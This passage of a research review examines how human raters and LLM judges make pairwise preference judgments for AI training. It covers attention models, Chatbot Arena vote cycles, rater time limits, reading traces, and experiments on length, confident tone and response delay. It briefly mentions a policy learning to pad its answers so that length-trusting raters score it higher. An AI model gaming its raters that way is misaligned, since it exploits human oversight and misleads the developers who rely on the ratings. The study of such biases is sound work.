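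Wang also assumes that workers' beliefs about the jobs are right on average. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, show that a researcher who doesn't know what people believe can still recover how their observed circumstances affect payoffs and information costs, if those circumstances vary enough. But if people also differ in unobserved ways, the researcher cannot recover their beliefs unless those beliefs are close to the truth. A rater who still trusts length after the policy has learned to pad its answers has the kind of false belief that the researcher may be unable to recover.

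### The worth of a single label

Even when the developer knows β and η, low attention makes each choice less informative. Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information, and the number of observations needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to it. If q is the probability of choosing A, then according to Xing the information that one choice gives about the difference in value is

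β² × q × (1 − q)

In a logit choice model, β measures how strongly a rater's choice depends on the difference in reward between two responses. Each label provides at most β²/4 of Fisher information about that difference. When choices are near even, halving β cuts the information to about a quarter, so the developer needs about four times as many labels for the same precision.

Xing also gives a lower limit on the number of labels needed just to find out which response is better. Suppose A is either better by 1 or worse by 1, and the developer wants to be wrong at most 5% of the time. The developer needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1, and no number is enough when β is 0.

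An even split in votes can mean that raters saw no difference between two responses and picked at random. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats a choice as most informative when the two responses are about equally likely to win, but a developer who buys more votes whenever the vote is close may be spending most of the budget on random choices. Xing recommends spending it on more attentive judgments and on records of the judging process, such as response times. In a perceptual task, response times revealed how large a difference was when the choices alone did not.

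### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Leans and multipliers are hard to observe, but Xing's model implies that real choices may fail to add up along chains, which we can test. Xing looked for such failures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site's leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score.

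The data contained 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 non-tied votes. Xing then removed models with no link to the main group, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The test uses a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to split the log-odds for the 74 pairs into the part that one score per model can explain and the part that it cannot. The unexplained part consists of cycles, in which the log-odds around a loop of models do not sum to zero. The cyclic share is the fraction of the squared log-odds that these cycles account for. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry scores were correct. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulated votes and was 4.2% in the real votes.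 A share that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

A single score per model describes the Arena votes closely but not fully. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after Xing's rough correction for noise. The same measure gives a cyclic share of about 31% for the three-response example. The Arena result does not suggest inconsistencies large enough to cause reversals like the one in that example throughout the leaderboard.

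The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing attributes this to many uninformative ties diluting the pattern. That is plausible, but visitors may well declare a tie because they failed to notice a difference. In that case, the main analysis leaves out many of the votes in which limited attention mattered most.

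Cycles can also arise when everyone reads carefully. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Arena votes mix different people and prompts, which Xing acknowledges could produce the cycles. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from the same site to show that a single Bradley-Terry ranking can serve groups of users badly when their preferences differ.

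Xing also had to use whichever pairs the site had chosen to compare. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that pairs are sampled without bias, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, and the fitted scores can change with the mix of pairs.

The test can also miss a bias towards long answers. If the bias adds an amount to each response's score that depends only on its length, it produces no cycles, so it could be strong even when the cyclic share is zero.

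### Votes between near-copies

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to test for a more specific departure from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which votes between related models are more lopsided than the models' scores imply. They measured this with a multiplier on the score gap, like Xing's β, but they fixed the groups of related models before looking at any votes, which kept them from fitting a separate multiplier to every pair.

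Related models were easier to separate than their scores implied. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, the larger of two Llama 3 models beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against the attention account, which they take to predict less decisive votes on hard-to-distinguish pairs. The objection is weaker than it looks because Xing's formula leaves β free, so it can be high for near-copies. When two answers share most of their wording, the one sentence where they differ may be easy to find. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models). If those who noticed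 no difference tended to call a tie, the remaining votes would come disproportionately from people who had noticed one. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, but they stay above 1.

In a newer set of Arena votes, pairs of models whose answers differed more in length had less decisive votes. Each standard deviation of difference in length was associated with a reduction of about 8% in the multiplier. Voters may have let length distract them from quality, or answers of very different lengths may be harder to compare, but the data don't establish either explanation.

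Bakshi and colleagues also tested giving every pair of models its own multiplier, following Xing. This improved the prediction of new votes by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry scores on pairs absent from training. We would expect this from non-identification, since votes alone give little basis for telling which pairs differ from the rest. Training methods that adjust β from batch to batch face the same difficulty if they rely only on the choices. A correction based on how the models were related predicted new votes better, mostly because it handled ties better, but it left the leaderboard order almost unchanged.

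These tests are about models, whose scores average over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 when they compared pairs of summaries from the same policy with other pairs in an older set of human judgments. The effect did not appear in the training portion by itself, and they consider it unresolved whether reward models share the problem.

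## How long raters get and how much they read

Most public information about raters' deadlines comes from raters who talked to reporters. In September 2025, contractors who rate Google's AI responses told the Guardian that the timer for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of about 500 words each. Wired reported that month that some Google raters had only five minutes.

### Deadlines and instructions

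Raters already faced short deadlines in 2023. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg on documents showing that raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Six contractors said that their tasks had become more numerous and complex as Google competed with OpenAI. They judged answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in either.

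The guidelines also limited how much checking raters had to do. Raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and when judging helpfulness they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error.

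These instructions affect what we should count as a rater's mistake, because the employer's guidelines largely determine what the rater is rewarded for. A rater who doesn't look up the date of a film is doing the job correctly, even if the user would want the date to be right. A developer who treated that rater's choices as evidence about factual accuracy would misread them. Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that ratings did not directly affect its models' output.

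Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, reports that from December 2024 raters at GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies Google with raters, could no longer skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. They were instead told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the missing knowledge. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that it uses the ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work.

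Google's reply is reasonable if Google keeps formatting scores separate from judgments of which answer is better. But if raters who can't follow the medical content of two answers have to give one overall verdict, they will mostly understand the layout, tone and length, and would base their verdict on those even if they worked carefully.

In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working on a contract for a leading AI lab describes similar pressure. She says the client dramatically cut the time for each task and didn't pay her for tasks that ran over. A rater in that position can't go even a minute over the limit to become more certain without losing the whole fee. This is closer to Sims's fixed capacity for information than to a model in which a rater can always get more information with proportionally more effort.

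Reading the responses is only part of a rater's job. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors judge ChatGPT's answers to real users. Contractors read the prompt, which can be a whole conversation, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. The instruction guide asks for helpful and accurate answers in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and other documents tell contractors to discourage flattery. Under a fixed time limit, writing the summary and critiques would leave less time for reading.

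### Raters who do not judge at all

Some raters apparently do not compare the responses at all. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who all said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI. One had used it anyway and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the practice and it removes anyone it catches. A fourth person, who had worked on models for several AI companies, said they would either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worse response on purpose.

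Raters who choose at random pull every comparison towards an even split. Suppose 73% of attentive raters would prefer response A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the share falls to 71% and the gap to 0.89. One saboteur in twenty has the same effect, assuming saboteurs can tell which response is worse as well as other raters can. This is because a saboteur always reverses the choice they would otherwise have made, while choosing at random reverses that choice only half the time.

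Neither random choices nor AI use accounts for raters' preference for long answers. Random choices weaken every preference, including the one for length. AI use could matter more, because a rater who asks a chatbot which response is better passes on whatever leanings the chatbot has. The people who look for AI use watch for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and very quick work, so they are more likely to catch a contractor who had a chatbot write a critique than one who only had it pick the winner.

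### What the testimony can establish

An anonymous rater's account can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Google does not publish the number of contractors who work on its AI. The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000, and Bloomberg spoke to six. One contractor admitted choosing at random, but the number who do so might be a handful or thousands.

The people who talk to reporters also tend to be the ones with a grievance. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), an account of Wired's report, says that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025. Some of them allege that their employers were punishing them for organising over pay and conditions. Raters in a dispute have a reason to describe the work at its worst, and those who fear dismissal have a good reason to stay anonymous. They seem unlikely to misremember the number on a timer,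 but their view that the timer made their ratings worse is more open to doubt, since raters seldom learn which of their ratings were wrong.

Reporters saw documents for the three-minute deadline, the December 2024 instruction and the ban on using AI, so the evidence for these is stronger than for claims based on memory alone. The documents don't show how often raters used all the time available, or whether their ratings were used to train a reward model.

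Raters may also be mistaken about how their employers monitor them. Ed Stackhouse, one of the few raters to give his name, told Bloomberg that an AI system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen, his employer, handled performance reviews. But raters who believe that slow work counts against them have reason to hurry whether or not the system exists.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. More than half of those who get an estimated time for each task said it is often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly get tasks without adequate training. The union campaigns for these workers, and its sample covers several kinds of data work. The survey is decent evidence that complaints about short time estimates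 are widespread among the workers it reached, but it did not measure their accuracy.

### Reading time and checking time

We can use reading speed to estimate how much checking each timer allows. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Reading two 500-word responses therefore takes about 4.2 minutes at the average speed, 5.7 minutes at 175 words a minute and 3.3 minutes at 300.

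The table shows how many minutes remain after one full reading, or how much of the text a reader gets through if time runs out first.

| Timer | Slow reader (175 words a minute) | Average reader (238) | Fast reader (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24.3 left | 25.8 left | 26.7 left |
| 15 minutes | 9.3 left | 10.8 left | 11.7 left |
| 5 minutes | reads 875 of 1,000 words | 0.8 left | 1.7 left |
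| 3 minutes | reads 525 words | reads 714 words | reads 900 words |

Raters also have to read the prompt. At 84 words, the average in the reading experiment described below, it would take 21 of the 48 seconds that an average reader has left under a five-minute timer. However, the 500-word figure comes from raters with a 15-minute timer, and raters with shorter deadlines may have had shorter texts. The last two rows therefore show what would happen if the texts were equally long.

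Suppose each response makes ten factual claims, one every 50 words, and a web search to check one claim takes a minute. With 30 minutes, an average reader can check all 20 claims. With 15 minutes they can check ten, so if one claim is false and they choose which to check at random, they have an even chance of finding it. With five minutes they can't check any. Cutting the timer from 30 minutes to 15 halves the total time but removes about 60% of the time for checking, because reading takes just as long.

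Longer responses make this worse. Under the same 15-minute timer, a rater could read two 300-word responses and check all 12 of their claims. Two 800-word responses would take 6.7 minutes to read, leaving time to check only eight of their 32 claims. So an error is harder to catch in a long answer, even for a rater who reads every word and does not care about length.

Raters don't have to read or check everything. A rater who finds a fatal error in the first paragraph can stop there, and many responses contain nothing that needs looking up. The calculation gives an upper limit on how thorough a rater could be, and records of reading suggest that raters are often much less thorough than that.

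### A record of what raters read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read while they made pairwise comparisons. They took 1,000 pairs at random from the "helpful" part of a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, after excluding the longest tenth and the most trivial pairs. They hired 300 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each judged ten pairs, so every pair had three raters.

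The text on the screen was blurred, and participants moved the cursor over words to reveal them. The software logged where the cursor was and for how long, and counted a word as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. This method is a cheap substitute for eye tracking, which needs special equipment and a laboratory visit. Earlier research found that the two methods give similar results about how people read.

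By this measure, participants read an average of 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompt. Readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the", so these figures don't mean that participants ignored almost half of the text. De Langis and colleagues expected coverage well below 100%.

Participants seldom skipped words at the beginning of a response and skipped more as it went on. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). These counts must use a stricter definition of skipping than the coverage figure does, since skipping 45% of an average response would mean skipping about 61 words.

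Two explanations fit this record equally well. A rater who spots a serious fault early may sensibly stop reading that response. The less comfortable explanation is that a rater may pick a favourite from the opening lines and general look of the two responses, and then pay less attention to the other one. Either would leave more unread words at the end of the rejected response.

Participants went back to some part of the text in 54% of judgments. They returned to the response they went on to choose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. It may be, but rereading the rejected response would be at least as good a way to test the choice, in case the rater had missed something good in it.

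When raters skip the end of a response, the unread text still adds length, which can make the response look thorough, and mistakes in that text don't lower its rating. De Langis and colleagues do not report whether participants skipped a larger share of longer responses, which would be useful to test with their data.

### Why reading more did not mean agreeing more

de Langis and colleagues compared pairs of raters who agreed with pairs who disagreed. Those who agreed had read 58% of the words and those who disagreed had read 57%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.68). They conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the judgments, while accepting that it could sometimes make a rater miss something relevant.

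Efficient skimming could produce this result. If raters stop reading once they are sure enough, the words they skip would rarely have changed their minds. They would read little of easy pairs, where they agree anyway, and more of hard pairs, where they often disagree despite the extra reading. This difference could hide an increase in agreement from reading more of a given pair.

Raters can also agree because they make the same error. For example, three raters might all choose the better-looking of two responses because they stopped reading before its last paragraph, which recommends a dangerous dose. They would agree completely and all be wrong. If one of them read to the end and switched, that rater's judgment would improve, but two of the three possible pairs of raters would now disagree.

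Raters can also agree just as often when they are usually wrong as when they are usually right. Two raters who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and so will two who are each right only 30% of the time. The experiment had no correct answers to compare the judgments with, so its agreement figures don't show whether its raters were usually right or usually wrong.

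Overall agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.25. If the two options are equally popular, that corresponds to two raters agreeing about 62% of the time. The participants matched the original dataset's label in 59% of cases. When two raters agreed, both had dwelt on only 16% of the words that at least one of them had dwelt on, compared with 13% when they disagreed. So raters can reach the same verdict from mostly different parts of the text, or from something that doesn't depend on the words at all.

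### Limits of the reading record

The responses in the experiment averaged about 136 words and the longest had 338, while the raters who spoke to the Guardian described responses of about 500. If people skip the ends of 136-word answers, they probably skip more of longer ones, but the experiment did not test that.

The interface also kept participants from glancing down a response to pick out a heading or a bold phrase, because they had to uncover the words with the cursor. This may have reduced the influence of formatting, although the length of each blurred block was presumably still visible. Uncovering the words slowed reading too. Those who agreed spent 315 milliseconds per word on the responses and those who disagreed spent 338, or 190 and 178 words a minute, well below Brysbaert's average. At that pace, two 500-word responses would take more than five minutes to read.

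The interface makes each word take longer to read, so it may have caused some of the skipping, but it may also have helped people concentrate. In a pilot of the interface, 20 of 68 people mentioned the cursor in their comments. Seven disliked it because it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because it helped them focus.

Pay is another likely cause of skipping. Participants received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. An average pair and its prompt had 300 to 350 words, so at Brysbaert's reading speed the ten pairs alone would take about 14 minutes to read. Anyone who skimmed finished sooner for the same money. de Langis and colleagues do not mention a time limit, so the skipping they recorded may have happened without one. They suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, which would give raters a reason to read to the end. They also excluded the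 1.9% of judgments in which the participant read under a tenth of the words, so their data omit the least attentive work.

### Response times in a task with right answers

Unlike the reading experiment, a second dataset has a known correct answer and a known difference between the options. Xing reanalysed data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one whose angle was closer to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so every pair had an exact gap, from no difference to three steps in favour of either bar. They also recorded how long each choice took and where the person looked.

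Participants differed greatly in how well they saw the gap. Each additional step in the gap raised the log-odds of choosing correctly by 1.14 on average, but by only 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a gap of one step, the least sensitive participant would pick the right bar 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. These are differences in the attention multiplier, although in this task they may reflect eyesight as much as effort.

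Xing finds that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The closer bar was equally likely to be on the left or the right, so people chose the left bar about half the time whether the gap was one step or three. Knowing that someone chose the left bar is therefore almost no help in guessing the size of the gap.

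People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while identifying which of the four possible sizes it was (zero, one, two or three steps) can take up to two bits. A developer would therefore need to average many response times to estimate the gap in a given pair.

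People tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. For a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about four-fifths of the effect of one step in quality. If the bars were equally close, an extra second on one would correspond to about a 71% chance of choosing it. Xing notes that the direction of cause is uncertain, because people may look longer at an option they have already begun to favour. The same uncertainty applies to the raters who went back to the response they chose.

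### From bars to paragraphs

Response times can help developers tell close calls from hidden differences only if the rater at least partly perceives the difference. With the bars, all the evidence is on the screen, and people decide faster when the gap is larger because it is easier to see. But a rater who doesn't notice that a tax answer relies on a repealed rule may take as long as they would over a real near-tie.

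In the bar task, an extra second of looking is a small sign of interest, but time spent on a response mostly reflects how much there is to read. An average reader takes 25 seconds to read an extra 100 words. If the gaze effect in the bar task applied directly, those 25 seconds would add almost 23 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response, and raters would practically never choose the shorter one. They often do, so the bar-task estimate can't be applied directly to reading time. An analyst would have to adjust for length before treating any remaining difference in time as a sign of which response a rater prefers.

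One result from the reading experiment does agree with the bar task. Raters who disagreed had spent about 7% longer per word than raters who agreed, as we would expect if people slow down when the choice is close. But a slow reader might also be checking a claim carefully, and a fast one might have found an obvious winner or just picked the longer answer. The bar task avoided this ambiguity because the experimenters knew how much the bars differed and could tell what a fast choice meant.

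Working conditions would also distort the times. A 15-minute limit cuts off the longest and possibly most careful judgments, and raters who lose their pay for running over will submit before they have finished thinking. Raters who think their employer is tracking their speed may hurry on every task. Companies that already log decision times could test how much these pressures matter by also recording the time limit and text length for each choice, and by having experts determine the right answer for a sample of pairs.

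## Experiments that vary length, confidence or format

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested whether length itself raises ratings by lengthening reviews of scientific papers without improving them.

### Padding a review

The team recruited 458 people who had reviewed for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. It chose ten reviews, each of a different paper, and wrote a padded version of each by hand. To pad them, the team turned the headings of the review form into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in later sections, spelled out multiple-choice answers in words and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Each participant received one of the papers with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random, and rated the review on a 7-point scale. None of them had seen the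 review before, and the team did not tell them the study was about length.

The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. One person's rating of a padded review is higher than another person's rating of the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.58 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Padding raised ratings most on whether the review covered everything it should (0.83 points on a 5-point scale) and least on whether the reviewer understood the paper (0.25 points). Coverage is probably the easiest of these qualities to guess from the amount of text.

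This trial nearly held the content fixed, because the added words repeated things already in the review, the form or the paper, which participants also had. If anything, the padding made the reviews worse, since a reader had to read almost three times as many words to find the same points.

The effect also appeared among experienced reviewers. The gain was 0.58 points among the 334 ordinary reviewers and 0.39 among the 124 who had overseen other reviewers, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. The participants were unpaid volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and Goldberg and colleagues accept that people might try harder if their ratings mattered. Each participant also saw only one version. Repetition would be much easier to spot if a rater saw the padded text beside its original, so the 64% does not predict the results of pairwise comparisons.

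### Long wrong answers against short right ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied both the length and the accuracy of answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 did not follow instructions. Six kinds were about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one kind was correct, three had factual errors of increasing seriousness, one had spelling mistakes and one had grammatical mistakes.

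Pairing every kind of answer with every other kind, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers judged about 14 each. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts because they held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also judged the answers.

Wu and Aji report their results as Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, with 174 points equal to a score gap of 1. The table converts their ratings into the share of comparisons that the first answer would win, counting a tie as half a win.

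| Comparison | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct over short correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Long correct over long with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Long with major errors over short correct | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Long with major errors over long ungrammatical | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

In Wu and Aji's experiment, the crowd preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, while the experts strongly preferred the correct one. Wu and Aji also stress that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers with bad grammar. But the gap was only 10 Elo points for the crowd, which is close to a tie, and the experts preferred the answers with bad grammar.

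The major errors were fairly obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga, which a reader would have had reason to doubt without looking anything up. The crowd workers could submit a judgment after 20 seconds, enough time for an average reader to read about 80 words, but a pair of long answers had about 200. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, and may have done better because they spent longer, were more educated, or both.

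When both answers were correct, the experts favoured the longer one about as often as the crowd did, although Wu and Aji found that the experts leaned towards long text the least when choices were counted by word length. The two groups differed much more in how they treated errors. Between two long answers, the experts chose the correct one over the one with major errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% for the crowd. So the crowd's odd ranking seems to come more from a weak response to mistakes than from an unusual taste for length, and correcting their choices for length would not remove that weakness. The expert figures come from only 200 comparisons, so they are much less precise than the crowd's.

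Asking the crowd about accuracy separately did not help. On that question, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with major errors scored 955. Random choosing would also keep every rating close to the starting value of 1,000.

Wu and Aji did not hold the content fixed. A correct 100-word answer has room for more good advice than a correct 50-word one, so preferring it may be sensible. Their experiment does show that many workers either accepted serious errors in exchange for length or did not notice the errors.

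### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone. They gave five language models of the time a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two other instructions asked for complex or simple language, and a baseline condition had no such instruction. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them for each type of error, about 60 per condition. This is how often each group marked an output as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

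| Instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Most the crowd can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowd's figure by the researchers', which assumes every error the crowd marked was real. The crowd ranked the authoritative outputs the most accurate of the three, but the researchers ranked them the least accurate.

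The researchers' percentages come from small samples. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs, so it does not show that an authoritative tone made the models less accurate. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is far too large to explain by small samples, since it was about 16 points even without an instruction about tone.

The models wrote new answers for each condition, so the content varied along with the tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% in the baseline. We therefore can't attribute the crowd's lower error count to tone alone. But the researchers' checks rule out the possibility that the confident answers looked more accurate because they were more accurate.

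The crowdworkers may have missed so many errors because they had little time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 to check a pair of outputs for errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and both outputs and check each output for seven kinds of error. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they hardly had time to do so. Workers this rushed have to guess at accuracy, and they may rely on tone because they notice it immediately.

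Rushed fact-checking doesn't fully explain the crowd workers' ratings, though, because they also marked less repetition than the researchers did, and a reader can notice repetition without searching the web. The crowd marked 1.2% of the authoritative outputs as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For the baseline outputs, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Either the workers did not read closely, or a good impression of the answer made them more lenient about everything in it.

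Another part of the experiment supports the idea that a general impression influences workers' ratings. The researchers sometimes paired an output with the wrong prompt. Workers correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though a mismatched prompt does not make a statement false.

The cautious outputs, which expressed uncertainty, got the worst overall ratings, and assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 across all outputs. Yet the cautious tone may have made workers more alert, since they marked the most errors in these outputs even though there were fewer to find. If developers train on overall ratings like these, they would reward the model for dropping wording that may make readers more alert.

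In the first part of the research, a separate group of workers gave the overall ratings. Comparing these with the error marks, Hosking and colleagues estimated that a refusal lowered the rating by 0.95 points on a 5-point scale and a factual error by 0.35. They took this as a sign that overall ratings under-represent accuracy, which is a reasonable reading for a developer who uses the ratings. The estimates are weaker evidence of what raters value, because people can't penalise an error they haven't seen, and the workers who marked errors missed most of them.

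Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Si and others, which found that people can also rely too much on AI explanations that are convincing but wrong.

### Waiting as a sign of thought

The delay before an answer appears is a cue that doesn't make the answer longer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) built a chat page on GPT-4o and randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. The text then arrived at the same speed for everyone. Each person used the assistant for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague, and then rated its responses as a whole.

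People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20 seconds, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Usefulness ratings were also higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but this evidence is weaker because the p-value was 0.028 and the team tested seven ratings. Ratings of trust, clarity, relevance and understanding of the task did not change.

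Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Tan and colleagues also mention earlier research on image generators, in which users sometimes rated the same picture higher after a longer wait.

In the chat experiment, GPT-4o answered whatever each person typed, so the conversations differed from person to person. WSN, New York University's student newspaper, wrongly reported that the answers were identical in this experiment too. Because the researchers assigned the delays at random and people sent similar numbers of prompts in each group, the answers should have been about equally good on average. They excluded 63 people whose actual delays ran too far over the intended ones, which could have made the groups less comparable.

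Raters who compare stored responses don't see how long the model took, so response time rarely enters training data directly as a cue. The result matters because the participants were not under time pressure, as Wen Yin, one of the researchers, told WSN. Developers offer slower modes that work through a problem for longer and are meant to be more accurate, so a user could reasonably learn to associate waiting with care. Felicia Tan pointed out that a designer could abuse this association by slowing a model down to make it seem more powerful.

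Tan and colleagues also cite an experiment that used colour to mark how certain or contested parts of an answer were. The highlights slowed readers down and encouraged critical reading, but too many interruptions became a burden. This suggests that visual emphasis can direct readers to an answer's weak points as well as make a weak answer look good. The experiments on length, tone and speed don't isolate the effect of headings, lists or bold type, although formatting should be the easiest feature to vary on its own, because a program can remove it without changing the words.

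### Judges without a clock

In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 favoured the longer of two correct answers more strongly than either group of people did. Because GPT-4 is never short of time, this is evidence against shortage of time as the explanation for the preference for length.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examine why LLM judges prefer long answers. They divide perceived quality into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and similar traits that do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

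In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark in different styles. GPT-4 then judged each styled answer against an ordinary GPT-4 answer, so a 50% win rate would mean no preference. Detailed answers won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%. Human judges gave similar results, 61.6% and 10.8%.

Hu and colleagues then changed desirability while keeping their measure of information about the same. An answer pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. GPT-4 therefore did not prefer answers just for being longer, and they conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information.

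That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as information. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much new material the answer adds once the instruction is known. By that measure, an unnecessary paragraph can still add information. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a very long discussion, while people preferred the shorter answer. Pasting an answer three times is also a much cruder trick than the padding that fooled the NeurIPS reviewers, so the result does not show whether GPT-4 would have caught that padding.

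Another comparison matched detailed answers with reference answers in the same 200-word length band. GPT-4's preference for the detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, and people's fell from 61.6% to 56.0%. Measured from an even 50% split, matching the lengths removed about two-thirds of GPT-4's preference and about half of people's. The remaining preference may partly reflect better content and partly differences in length within a band.

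Time pressure may not be the whole cause of the preference for length. GPT-4 processes every word of both answers and doesn't get bored or work for hourly pay, so if it still prefers longer answers, the preference can arise without hurry. The most telling evidence comes from Wu and Aji's experiment, where GPT-4 sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one even after pointing out the errors in its explanation. More time would not obviously help a judge that does this.

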